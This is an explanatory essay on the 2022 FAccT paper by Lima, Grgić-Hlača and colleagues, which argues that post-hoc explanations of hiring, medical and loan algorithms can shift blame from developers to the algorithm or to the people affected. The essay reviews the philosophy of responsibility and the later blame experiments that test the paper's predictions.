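# Nina Grgić-Hlača and co-authors on the conflict between explainable and accountable decision algorithms

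## Explanations, responsibility and what the 2022 paper claims

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research develops methods for making an algorithm's workings or decisions understandable to a given audience. Its supporters hope, among other things, that explanations will help people work out who is responsible when an algorithm does harm. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argued that explanations can instead obscure who is responsible. An algorithm that gives reasons for its decisions may seem like something people can blame. A person who receives an explanation may seem to have had some control over the outcome. Both impressions draw attention away from the company that built the algorithm, and the company can encourage them.

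The paper appeared at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, in Seoul in June 2022. Gabriel Lima, the first author, and Meeyoung Cha worked at the South Korean university KAIST and the Institute for Basic Science. Jin Keun Jeong worked at Kangwon National University, and Nina Grgić-Hlača at two Max Planck institutes in Germany. Grgić-Hlača studied information science and philosophy in Zagreb, according to a profile on Underline, a site for conference talks. She researches algorithmic fairness and decisions that people make with a machine's help.

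Much of that research concerns what people think of algorithms that judge other people. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, used criminal risk prediction as their case. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and Weller (2022) examined how people's demographics and personal experience relate to their views of bail algorithms, and Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on discrimination in hiring. A 2021 bail study by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, cited in the 2022 paper on explainable and accountable algorithms, had already moved from fairness to moral responsibility.

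The 2022 paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no new experiment. It combines philosophical accounts of blame with published findings in psychology, then draws conclusions for law. But its main claims are predictions about what people will think when an algorithm provides explanations. The authors mostly phrase these predictions with "could" and "may". This caution is fair, because in the experiments available to them, people blamed algorithms whether or not the algorithms provided explanations.

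### A hiring case

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a hiring case. Herbert, a human resources manager, must fill an important management position. His company uses software to rank the applicants, and it ranks April, a Black woman, too low to stay in the running because of her race and gender.

The firm that built the software is the designer, or developer. Lima and colleagues treat everyone involved in building it, including programmers and executives, as one collective actor, and they mainly have corporations in mind. Herbert and his employer are the user. April is the decision subject, whom the 2022 paper calls the "patient" even outside medicine. Users have power over decision subjects and depend on designers. Lima and colleagues leave most of the question of users' responsibility to future work, which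 is a sizeable omission because the best arguments for explanation are about the user.

April and Herbert might get an account of the ranking in two quite different ways. The designer could build an interpretable model, which a person can follow from input to output. A linear regression is the usual example: it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so that with a handful of readable inputs Herbert could redo the sum on paper. Or the designer could build a model too complex to follow and attach a method that produces an account of each decision afterwards, a post-hoc explanation. Such accounts come in several forms:

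- Feature importance shows which inputs weighed most in a decision, for instance April's work experience or her postcode.
- A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a classification, such as one region of a brain scan.
- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to come out otherwise: with two more years of experience, say, April would have made the shortlist.

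The argument of the 2022 paper is about post-hoc explanations. Its authors regard interpretable models as part of the remedy.

### Blame, answerability and accountability

"Responsible" can mean several things in April's case, and the argument uses more than one of them. Blame is a negative moral judgment of someone for something that happened. Lima and colleagues take their account of blame from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that to blame a person is to judge that the reasons behind their conduct have damaged a relationship, and to revise that relationship accordingly.

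The philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of moral responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). Attributability concerns a person's character, and Lima and colleagues set it aside as a poor fit for machines. Answerability means being open to assessment for the reasons one takes to justify an action. Accountability, in Shoemaker's usage, means being open to sanction, including angry reproach, for flouting the demands that define a relationship. In his example of a marriage, George is answerable for buying Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and she is disappointed in him. He is accountable for his affairs, and she swings a golf club at him when she finds out about them.

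Smith (2012), in a reply with the same main title, objected that George is answerable in both cases and has merely done something worse in the second. On her view, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. The 2022 argument doesn't depend on whether Smith is right, but it may be stronger if she is, because an algorithm that appears to cite its reasons would then appear to have the one thing that all moral responsibility depends on.

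Political scientists use "accountability" in a more institutional sense. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Without possible consequences, Bovens argued, the actor is only handing over information. Transparency alone is not accountability either, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Work on algorithms typically uses this definition, according to a literature survey cited in *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021).

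A post-hoc explanation seems to provide little of what Bovens's definition requires. A chart of the features behind April's score describes a model's output, but it does not explain why the designer chose that training data or why Herbert's employer bought the product, and it does not require either of them to answer questions. Lima and colleagues use a sense of accountability close to Shoemaker's when they argue that algorithms can look blameworthy, and Bovens's sense when they discuss remedies. One can apply without the other, since a regulator could continue to sanction a developer whom the public does not blame. The philosophical article *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* argues for separating everyday praise and blame from organised systems of rules and sanctions, because those systems offer moral benefits that ordinary blame cannot.

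Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for past harm, while forward-looking responsibility is a duty to secure good outcomes. Forward-looking responsibility can lead to backward-looking responsibility. In an example from Lima and colleagues, someone commits to ensuring that an algorithm does not discriminate against women. If a later audit finds that it favours men, it is appropriate to blame or punish that person.

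### The responsibility gap

Perhaps no one is responsible for what happened to April. The phrase "responsibility gap" goes back to 2004, when Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines undermine the ordinary conditions for holding anyone responsible. Those conditions require that a person know the relevant facts about what she is doing and that she have control, meaning she can freely choose among alternatives in light of those facts.

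With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who meets these conditions. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is at fault. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the firm a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise overall waiting time, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

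Learning makes the knowledge condition harder to meet because a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read. The developer can only run test cases and observe the output. Learning also makes the control condition harder to meet when the system keeps learning while in use. Such a system improves by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works, and its behaviour comes to depend on surroundings that the developer never saw. Matthias describes the programmer as changing from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

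A hiring model that its developer trains once and then freezes raises the first problem much more than the second. Matthias also allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without properly warning of its dangers. The philosopher Deborah Johnson goes further and argues that responsibility gaps arise only when people decide to build and deploy systems they cannot control. Lima and colleagues discuss her view but don't need to settle whether it is right, because their thesis concerns whom people *take* to be responsible.

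### The case for explanation as the cure

Explanations should help close the gap if it arises from ignorance of how the machine works. Robbins (2019) set out the reasoning in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. Someone who knows which considerations produced an algorithm's output can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. Suppose an algorithm labels a convicted person high-risk because of their skin color. A judge can't tell this from the label alone, but can reject the label if an explanation reveals it. The explanation gives the judge control over the decision, and therefore responsibility for it.

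Robbins wrote that the explanation should go to the user, who has to judge whether the reasons are good. A heat map of a brain scan helps a physician but is probably meaningless to the patient. A rejected loan applicant may learn that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her without knowing whether it should have. Lima and colleagues cite Robbins for the idea that explanations let people trace responsibility to designers, users and decision subjects, a broader claim than he made.

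Robbins also did not think that all AI should have to provide explanations, since many uses carry little risk. Where the stakes are high, he argued, people can check an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. This last step seems too quick, because someone can know that skin color is a bad reason without being able to list every good one, let alone say how to weigh them.

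Baum and colleagues give the fullest version of the case, and they begin with two reasons to close the gap. The first is that a manager who can be blamed has a motive to be careful. The second is justice to April. A victim of a natural disaster has no one to be angry with, but people set up and used the system that harmed April, so she should be able to demand that one of them own up and make amends.

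It may be wrong to blame the developer, because many people worked on the product and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this output. The product may even be the least biased hiring system anyone could build, in which case its makers did nothing wrong, even though April still suffered discrimination. Baum and colleagues conclude that responsibility often requires a human in the loop, a person who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision. They accept exceptions where time is extremely short or the stakes are very low.

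However, putting Herbert in the loop is not enough. Suppose he follows the recommendation and rejects April, having good reason to trust an accredited system. He knows he is rejecting an applicant but cannot know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. If he is also given an explanation that lists race or gender, he knows that following the recommendation would be discriminatory. If the explanation lists April's university, hobbies and postcode, he may recall that the university is historically Black and compare her with similar candidates. Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors acknowledge that this does not always work, because a manager who knows little about biased models may not spot the bias behind an innocent-looking explanation.

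Baum and colleagues' more original argument starts from a case where Herbert and the system disagree. Herbert has good but inconclusive reasons for putting April among his top three, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or its output may reflect the fact that people with her particular qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues turn this into a dilemma. If the system agrees with Herbert, or his own reasons are conclusive, its advice is pointless. If it disagrees and might have improved his decision, the lack of an explanation undermines his responsibility. Someone might reply that Herbert could go by track records. They answer that his record and the system's may be equally good, and that success in picking the best applicant is hard to measure anyway.

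This argument is strong for a manager who has the time, authority and background knowledge to use an explanation. It requires the explanation to name the information that actually produced the recommendation, as its authors explicitly say. It does not cover the situation that most concerns Lima and colleagues, in which software nominally supports a human decision but in practice makes it, for example by screening out applications before a manager like Herbert reads them.

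Baum and colleagues also describe the system as having "motivating reasons", by which they mean only information that plays a certain role in producing its output. They add that this implies no awareness, but a rejected applicant who reads a list of the algorithm's reasons may assume that it does.

### The argument in outline

Blame responds to reasons, and a post-hoc explanation looks like a statement of reasons. Lima and colleagues therefore argue that people may see an explainable algorithm as more intentional or more capable than an opaque one, and blame it more. Experiments had already found that people blame algorithms for harm, so the researchers do not claim that this blame originates with explanations.

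Explanations may also shift blame to decision subjects. Advocates of counterfactual explanations say these help people contest decisions and get better results next time. But if April learns what she would have had to change, others may conclude that she controlled the outcome. The authors call this impression of control false and connect it with an established account of what meaningful human control requires.

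The last step is that designers, who choose what an explanation contains, can use it to play up the algorithm's part in a decision, or April's, and so play down their own. When they play up the algorithm's part, the authors call it "agency laundering", a borrowed term for distancing oneself from a morally suspect act by attributing the decision to an algorithm. This step depends on the other two, because a designer can exploit a misperception only if people are prone to it. But explanations could misdirect blame even if every designer were honest.

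One objection is that courts could hold developers liable whatever the public thinks. Lima and colleagues reply that public opinion influences how governments regulate new technology, and that liability rules at odds with it may provoke a backlash or discourage people from using beneficial systems. Their reply will be stronger in some areas of law than in others.

They still agree that explainable systems are necessary for the responsible use of decision-making algorithms, and they accept that parties other than the designer may share responsibility for a harm. They ask designers to prefer interpretable models, to consider at the outset whether a system needs post-hoc explanations, and to record the human choices made at every stage. They also call for binding law to settle in advance who owes what to whom.

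## Whether people blame an algorithm that gives reasons

The first claim of the 2022 paper is a prediction: people will tend to blame software like the system that ranked April more if it gives reasons for its ranking. Lima and colleagues reach this prediction in five steps:

1. To blame someone is to respond to the reasons they acted on, as Scanlon holds.
2. People who ask why an algorithm made a decision expect to hear its reasons, so they take a post-hoc explanation as a statement of reasons.
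3. An agent that acts on reasons seems to act intentionally, and people blame intentional harm more.
4. An explanation also makes an algorithm seem capable, and people blame an agent more if they think it could have prevented the harm.
5. People will therefore blame an algorithm that explains its decisions more than an opaque one, and the developer's part in the harm will be harder to see.

Intention and capacity each support the conclusion separately, so the argument can still hold if one of them fails. For intention, the authors cite research in which people treated robots as if they had beliefs and desires. For capacity, they cite people's tendency to follow algorithmic recommendations too readily, partly because they trust the accompanying explanations too much.

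The argument also depends on people being willing to blame a machine, and there is good evidence that many are. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) found that people blamed AI systems and human judges to a similar extent for bail decisions, but did not give the AI systems the same forward-looking duties.

People already blame machines, and an explanation is supposed to add to that blame. Researchers can test this by comparing how much people blame two machines that differ only in whether they explain their decisions.

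### What the psychology predicts

The claims about intention and capacity rest largely on *A Theory of Blame* (2014), by the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe. In an earlier account (2012), they described two tracks that lead to blame. When people think an agent did harm intentionally, they consider its reasons. They blame it very little if the reasons justify the act and a great deal if they don't. When people think the harm was unintentional, they ask whether the agent should have prevented it, and then whether it could have.

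On this theory, reasons can lower blame as well as raise it. Suppose the software rejects April for lack of experience, and she does lack experience. Someone who believes this was the software's reason ought to blame it less than someone who heard no reason and suspects a bad one. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that good reasons reduce blame, but they draw their conclusion about explainable systems in general. The psychology better supports the narrower prediction that people will blame a machine more when it gives a bad reason.

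A machine could also look very capable and still attract little extra blame. When harm is unintentional, capacity matters only if people think the agent had a duty to prevent the harm, and the bail study suggests that people assign fewer duties to machines than to humans.

### The authors' own test

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested the prediction in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, using three online experiments with US residents. Participants read a short story and rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI system, its developer and its user deserved.

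In the first experiment, 209 participants read a story close to April's. A technology firm called Systemy uses an AI system to decide whom to hire. Taylor, a woman who has just graduated from college, applies to be a software developer and receives a rejection email. One group read an email that gave no reason. For a second group, the email added that the AI system had decided this "because you do not have the necessary experience", and for a third, "because you are a woman".

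The second experiment had 406 participants and moved the story to a hospital emergency room. Taylor arrives after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and an AI system classifies her as non-critical. Depending on the version, the system gives no reason, cites her lack of pre-existing conditions, or cites the fact that she is a woman. After eight hours, she either sees a doctor and gets medication or has a heart attack and dies.

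The third experiment, with 538 participants, added stories about kidney failure and about African American patients. The researchers wanted a discriminatory reason that a real system might give. An employer would be unlikely to admit to rejecting women, but doctors may lawfully use race as a variable in some decisions about kidney disease.

The average blame ratings were as follows:

| Experiment | Who is rated | No reason | Neutral reason | Discriminatory reason |
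|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | AI system | 3.25 | 2.68 | 3.18 |
| | Developer | 3.51 | 3.78 | 5.25 |
| | User | 3.91 | 3.90 | 5.07 |
| Hospital, first | AI system | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.71 |
| | Developer | 4.27 | 3.96 | 4.96 |
| | User | 4.74 | 4.54 | 5.06 |
| Hospital, second | AI system | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.17 |
| | Developer | 3.88 | 4.02 | 4.88 |
| | User | 4.65 | 4.69 | 4.93 |

In all three experiments, participants who read a reason gave the system much higher marks for explaining its decision, so they did notice the explanations. But a neutral reason made no statistically significant difference to how much anyone was blamed, either in any single experiment or in all three pooled. In two of the three, participants blamed the AI about half a point less when it gave a neutral reason, although this could be chance. The confidence intervals include increases in blame of at most about two-thirds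 of a point in any experiment. This is fairly strong evidence against the general prediction, at least for explanations this simple.

The discriminatory reason should give the argument its strongest support, but these results are worse for it than the others. Participants thought that decisions with a sexist or racist reason were much less fair. In the hiring story, they blamed the developer 1.74 points more and the user 1.16 points more than when the system gave no reason, but they didn't blame the AI any more. In the first hospital experiment, they did blame the AI more when it gave a sexist reason than when it gave a neutral one, but only because they blamed it less when it gave a neutral reason than when it gave none.

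The effect sizes follow the same pattern. The type of reason accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer in the hiring experiment and 6 to 7% in the hospital experiments, but never more than 2% of the variation in blame for the AI. Blame for the hospital depended more on whether the patient died.

Participants therefore don't seem to have treated "because you are a woman" as the machine's own reason in the sense that matters for blame. They may have read it as evidence about the people who built and used the machine. Lima and colleagues suggest that people think machines lack the mental capacities that prejudice requires. If so, the weakest premise is the second one, that people take a post-hoc explanation to give the kind of reasons they base blame on.

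The researchers also say that their results conflict with the hope that explanations will help people identify the responsible humans, which seems too pessimistic. Robbins's judge needed an explanation because it might reveal that a risk label depended on skin color. An explanation that reveals nothing wrong gives the judge no new grounds for blaming anyone. When the explanations in these experiments did reveal discrimination, participants blamed the developer more and, to a lesser extent, the user, as supporters of explainable AI would want. However, none of the stories included a disguised reason, such as a postcode that stands in for race, and a developer with something to hide would be unlikely to give a plainer reason.

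### Whether the machine takes blame away from its developer

Even if explanations did make people blame machines more, developers would benefit only if they were blamed less as a result. Lima and colleagues examined this by asking participants to explain their ratings of the AI. Two of the researchers categorized the answers and discarded those that were unclear or blamed no one in particular, which left 993 participants.

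The 417 people who stressed the machine's role in the decision, or said it was to blame, gave the AI about 1.8 points more blame than others did, and the developer about 0.3 points more. The 174 who rejected the idea of blaming a machine blamed the developer slightly less, though that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that some people may treat the AI and its developer as the same entity, while others may hold the developer responsible for the machine as they would hold a boss responsible for a subordinate.

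The 1.8-point difference is close to circular, because someone who writes that "the system is to blame" will give it a high blame rating. The difference for developers is more informative, but it is a correlation, and it may arise because some people are quicker to blame everyone.

Another group fits the 2022 argument better. The 443 participants who mentioned the system's programming, or the people behind it, blamed the AI about 1 point less and the developer about 0.5 points more. An explanation that drew attention away from the developer's work might therefore shift blame from the developer to the AI, even though the simple explanations in these experiments did not.

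The rating method may also hide some trade-offs in how people assign blame, because participants rated each party on a separate scale and could give all three the maximum. An injured person deciding whom to complain about or sue may have to choose among them.

### What the experiments leave open

The researchers kept each explanation to a single sentence so that everyone would understand it. A chart of feature weights or a highlighted brain scan might affect people differently. The cases were hypothetical, so the participants had not lost a job or a relative because of the software. In the hiring story, the company using the system is a software company, so some participants may have assumed that it had also built the system.

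A larger limitation comes from a failed manipulation in the third experiment. The researchers told some participants that the AI had learned whom to prioritize from past decisions, without explicit rules from its developers. This barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had, so the researchers dropped the manipulation from their main analysis. But Matthias's responsibility gap concerns machines that learn. Participants who imagined a programmer writing a rule against women had an obvious person to blame, and we can't tell from the experiments whom they would have blamed if they had believed that no one wrote such a rule.

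The researchers also did not ask how much blame Taylor deserved, so the results neither support nor undermine the claim that explanations shift blame to decision subjects. They did ask how intentional the AI's decision was, but the published analysis does not use the answers, which would have directly tested whether explanations make a machine's decisions look intentional.

### Intention and capacity in other experiments

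In *Moral Reasoning in a Digital Age*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) had participants make decisions themselves, with advice from an app. In the first of two experiments, 410 people decided which mushrooms to pick for a meal from 15 photographs. The app told everyone whether it classified each mushroom as edible. About half also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most to the classification, and similar example images. Everyone then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and poisoned a friend.

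On a scale from 1 to 7, average blame for the AI was 4.15 among people who saw no explanations and 3.72 among people who did. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and opposite to the 2022 paper's prediction that explanations increase blame. It did not replicate in a second experiment, with 501 participants, which tested three kinds of visual explanation separately. Average blame there was 4.72 without an explanation and between 4.53 and 4.62 with one, and none of the differences was significant.

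The second experiment also casts some doubt on the role of intention. Participants mostly rejected the idea that the AI had acted with intention, giving it an average rating of 1.79 out of 5, and these ratings barely correlated with blame (0.09). Intention may be linked to blame indirectly, since people who saw more intention in the AI also held it more responsible for its actions (a correlation of 0.43), and people who held it more responsible blamed it more (0.30). But the argument depends on explanations making a system seem more intentional, and the researchers did not establish whether they do.

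As in the 2023 experiments, people who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (a correlation of 0.63). Blaming the AI was not correlated with blaming oneself, and Leichtmann and colleagues found few signs that participants used the AI as a scapegoat for their own mistakes.

Capacity explains blame better in these experiments, at least as a general account. When participants explained their ratings, they mostly wrote about what each party should or could have done to prevent the poisoning. But an explanation doesn't necessarily make the machine look more capable. A heat map that highlighted the grass and ignored the mushroom would make the app look less capable, and would give the user a warning that a classification alone does not.

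Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues provide the best support for the capacity premise in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). They asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000, and gave them advice from an AI system manipulated to be wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of each car had raised or lowered the system's estimate.

People who saw these explanations found the system more transparent (a path coefficient of 0.192 in the researchers' statistical model). People who found it more transparent also tended to trust its competence more (0.796) and to attribute more responsibility for the outcome to the AI (0.664). This seems to fit the 2022 argument that an explanation makes a machine seem more capable, and people then hold it more responsible.

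However, only the first of these links is experimental. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but they measured transparency, competence and responsibility in the same questionnaire after the task. Someone with a good impression of the system might rate it highly on all three. The simple correlation between receiving an explanation and holding the AI responsible was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 200.

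"Responsibility" also meant something different in this experiment. Participants rated statements such as "The AI should get credit for most of what was accomplished on this task". Nobody in the task suffered harm, and participants never learned whether their answers were right. The results make it plausible that a machine seems more competent when it gives explanations, but they leave open whether people would then blame it when its advice hurts someone.

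### Why wording may matter more

A developer can say that a hiring system "considered your experience and decided to reject you", or that it "multiplied your years of experience by a weight and produced a score below the cutoff". Both explain the same calculation, but only the first describes the software as an agent with a mind.

In *Mindful Explanations*, Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether this difference matters, citing the 2022 paper as one of their inspirations. They first analyzed the language of 3,533 research articles on explainable AI and found that researchers often write that a model "considers" something or "makes decisions", and also use established technical metaphors such as "learns". They then used the first two expressions in an experiment with 199 participants.

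The participants read about a farming company that uses an AI model to manage its potato fields. The model uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater, and many people fall ill. In one version of the story, the model "can make decisions" and "considers" the pollution. In another, it takes in agricultural data and performs calculations, and the information about pollution "has an influence on the model's output". A third version contains no explanation.

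The explanation with mental verbs made the AI seem more aware of the harm it might cause, raising awareness ratings by 0.84 standard deviations compared with no explanation (95% interval 0.41 to 1.28). The difference for the mechanical explanation was 0.23, with an interval that included zero. An explanation can therefore make a machine seem more like an agent with a mind, as the argument requires, but this may depend on the verbs.

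The effect on responsibility is much less certain. At first, participants held the AI about equally responsible in all three versions. Hindennach and colleagues then told them that the experts who created the model knew about the fertilizer's side effects, and asked them to rate the experts and to rate the AI again. Participants who had read no explanation tended to lower their rating of the AI, by 0.43 standard deviations, while those who had read the mental verbs did not. The researchers conclude that such language conceals human responsibility.

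But the estimated difference behind this conclusion, 0.46, has an interval that includes zero (−0.17 to 1.08). People who read the mental verbs also held the experts less responsible, by 0.54, but that interval includes zero too (−1.21 to 0.11). With about 40 people reading each version of the story, the experiment was probably too small to settle the question. Both estimates are in the direction Lima and colleagues predicted, and a larger study would be worth running.

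Two further versions of the story, from earlier research, produced a clearer result. In these, a robot named Jarvis either "knows" or "does not know" that the fertilizer pollutes the groundwater. Participants held Jarvis less responsible when it did not know, by 0.81 standard deviations, and this time the interval excluded zero (−1.34 to −0.27). This is some evidence that people hold a machine more responsible when it appears to have mental states, such as knowledge of the harm. However, "knows" adds a fact to the story as well as changing its tone, and the same may be true of "considers".

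Wording might also partly account for why explanations made so little difference in the 2023 experiments. Every version of the hiring story, even the one without a reason, described the AI system as deciding whom to hire, so adding a reason may have done little more to make the software seem like a decision-maker. But this kind of language may also have no effect on blame. To find out, researchers would need to vary the wording and the presence of a reason independently and measure blame for the machine and its developer, which none of these experiments did.

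## Whether explanations move blame to decision subjects and users

In their 2022 paper, Lima and colleagues first discuss the machine. Their second argument is that the person who receives the explanation may seem to have had control and therefore to share responsibility.

The argument relies on the idea of meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven developed as a condition for keeping humans responsible for what autonomous systems do. Lima and colleagues summarize it as having two parts. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to a human's moral reasons relevant to the decision. *Tracing* requires someone to understand the system's capabilities and effects. If Herbert's company wants the most capable manager and its software marks April down for her race, the software fails to track the company's reasons. If nobody who built or bought the software understands that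 it can do this, tracing fails too.

According to Lima and colleagues, post-hoc explanations give a false impression of helping with tracing. Designers write them for a particular audience, and when that audience is April, she can look like the "someone" who understands the system. Lima and colleagues object mainly that the explanations are often poor. But even a perfect explanation of one decision would not be enough for tracing, which requires an understanding of what the system does in general. It would also come too late, because Matthias's conditions for responsibility concern what a person knows and controls when she acts, and April learns about the ranking only after it has led to her rejection. An explanation could make her responsible for how she applies next time, but not for the first rejection.

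### A loan refusal

Suppose a bank refuses to lend Maya $10,000. Its model is too complex to read, but for applicants like her it behaves as if it awarded points. An applicant gets one point for every $1,000 of annual income and two for every year in her current job. She loses one point for every $1,000 she asks for, and 12 if she was born abroad. The bank approves anyone with 24 points or more. Maya earns $40,000, has spent two years in her job and was born abroad, so her score is 40 + 4 − 10 − 12 = 22.

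The bank could truthfully give her either of these counterfactual explanations:

- If you had asked for $8,000, we would have approved the loan (24 points).
- If you had been born in this country, we would have approved the loan (34 points).

Maya can act on the first explanation. If the bank keeps the same model, she can reapply tomorrow for $8,000 and get it. She can't act on the second, but she could take it to a lawyer. It would also lead her to discover that an applicant with the same job and income who was born in the country could borrow up to $20,000, which the first explanation hides.

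Wachter and co-authors, who proposed counterfactual explanations, argued that they help people understand decisions, contest them and get a different result in future. The $8,000 explanation is good for getting a different result but nearly useless for contesting the decision, and the birthplace explanation is the reverse. Giving Maya both would have empowered her a good deal, so Lima and colleagues go too far in concluding that this kind of empowerment "is not meaningful". But they are right that it isn't control over the system. Maya controls how much she asks for, while the bank and its developer control the points, the cutoff and which factors count.

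Lima and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that post-hoc explanations can give people a false sense of understanding. Her example is the saliency map, which does not show what the model did with the parts it highlights. This criticism applies less to a counterfactual, because the bank can check it by running the model again with one number changed. A counterfactual is more likely to mislead people about Maya than about the model. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". Someone who hears that Maya would have been approved for $8,000 may conclude that she asked for more than she could afford, when the explanation shows only how much the model would have approved for her.

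According to Lima and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Smart object that some explanations give people nothing to act on, and that counterfactuals can depend on incoherent ideas about society, for example by ignoring that people can't change some social categories. It is indeed hard to say what Maya's life would have been like if she had been born elsewhere, since her schooling, job and income might all have been different. But a lawyer looking for discrimination doesn't need to know that, because the model fails a test that changes one field on the form and leaves the rest alone.

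A designer who takes seriously the complaint that people can't act on some explanations may decide to show applicants only the changes they can make. This would hide the birthplace penalty from every applicant, even if nobody intended to deceive them. It would also make applicants look responsible for the decisions, because the explanations would be full of things they could have done differently.

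### How people judge the person refused

No experiment appears to have tested this claim directly, by varying whether a decision comes with an explanation and measuring how much people blame the decision subject. The closest evidence is about whether people think the subject deserved the outcome.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in a small British city about automated decisions on matters such as loans, promotions and car insurance. Some decisions came with explanations of how much an input would have to change to alter the result, much like the counterfactuals Maya might get. One participant endorsed a refusal because the applicant could earn £2,000 more or ask for a smaller loan. Another thought a woman did not deserve her outcome because she could not have avoided it. These reactions are what one would expect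 from the 2022 argument.

The same researchers' online experiments give it less support. In the first, each of 325 participants saw one style of explanation throughout, or none. The style had no significant effect on whether they thought the person deserved the outcome "given their circumstances or behaviour". In the second, 65 participants compared four styles for the same applicant, and style did affect their judgments in the loan cases. They thought a refusal less deserved when the explanation described a similar past customer than when it described what would have had to change for the loan to be approved.

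Every version of that experiment included an explanation, so the counterfactual may have made applicants seem more deserving of refusal, or the comparison with a stranger may have made them seem less so. Someone can also deserve a refusal without being to blame for it. An applicant with a low income may "deserve" to be turned down in the sense that the bank applied a sensible rule, even though the applicant did nothing wrong.

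The evidence is stronger that people can shift blame from a machine to the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about harm involving generative AI. In one story, an AI system deletes business data from a server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

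About 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks gave the AI some fault in at least one story, which produced 97 sets of answers to follow. In 71 of them (73%), the victim, the user or both received a larger share of the fault once participants could no longer assign any to the AI. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because the remaining shares have to add up to 100%. But in 26 of the 95 cases where the researchers could correct for this (27%), the victim or user gained more than a proportional share, including 13 where the victim did. One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and cut the company's from 40% to 30%.

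The experiment did not vary explanations, and its victims had often been careless, whereas Maya only filled in a form. It also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI included both times, so some of the changes may have come from participants reconsidering their first answers. Still, it suggests how the first two arguments of the 2022 paper could work together. If an explanation led people to blame a machine, and the machine could not be held responsible under the law, some of the blame could shift to the person harmed. The first step is the weakest, because the experiments so far give little reason to think that explanations lead people to blame machines.

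### What designers stand to gain

Lima and colleagues think designers should accept responsibility for their systems, partly because designers profit from them and can usually best afford to compensate people. But they doubt designers will accept this responsibility when explanations offer them a way to avoid it.

The term "agency laundering" comes from the philosopher Alan Rubel and his co-authors. Maya's bank would be laundering its agency if it wrote that "our system has determined" that she is ineligible. It could instead move blame to Maya by dwelling on what she might have done differently and leaving out what it did itself. Lima and colleagues compare such choices to "dark patterns", website designs that steer people into acting against their own interests. They also warn of what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls ethics washing, in which a company adopts a superficial ethical measure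 to stave off regulation. For example, the bank could point to its explanations as proof that it needs no further oversight.

Participants in the 2023 experiments by Lima and colleagues blamed developers more when an explanation revealed discrimination, so developers have a reason to choose explanations carefully. Giving no explanation would protect a developer just as well as giving one that reveals no discrimination. Developers are therefore most tempted to be selective when a law or a customer requires an explanation without specifying its content.

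Martens and colleagues give an example of this kind of selection. A bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan had the income been above $3,000, the job tenure ten years longer and the amount $100,000 lower. It deliberately does not say that it would have approved the same application from a man. They warn that explanations can create an "illusion of accountability" while nobody properly examines the real reasons for a decision. Their example, like Maya's, is invented, so it is evidence only that banks could conceal reasons in this way.

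Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, make a more sweeping criticism: post-hoc explanations are "insincere-by-design" and cannot reveal the actual reasons for a decision or justify blame and resentment. Their criticism holds for an explanation that cites job stability when the model ignores it. But if the bank would in fact have approved Maya had she been born in the country, she has good grounds to resent the bank, whichever method produced the explanation.

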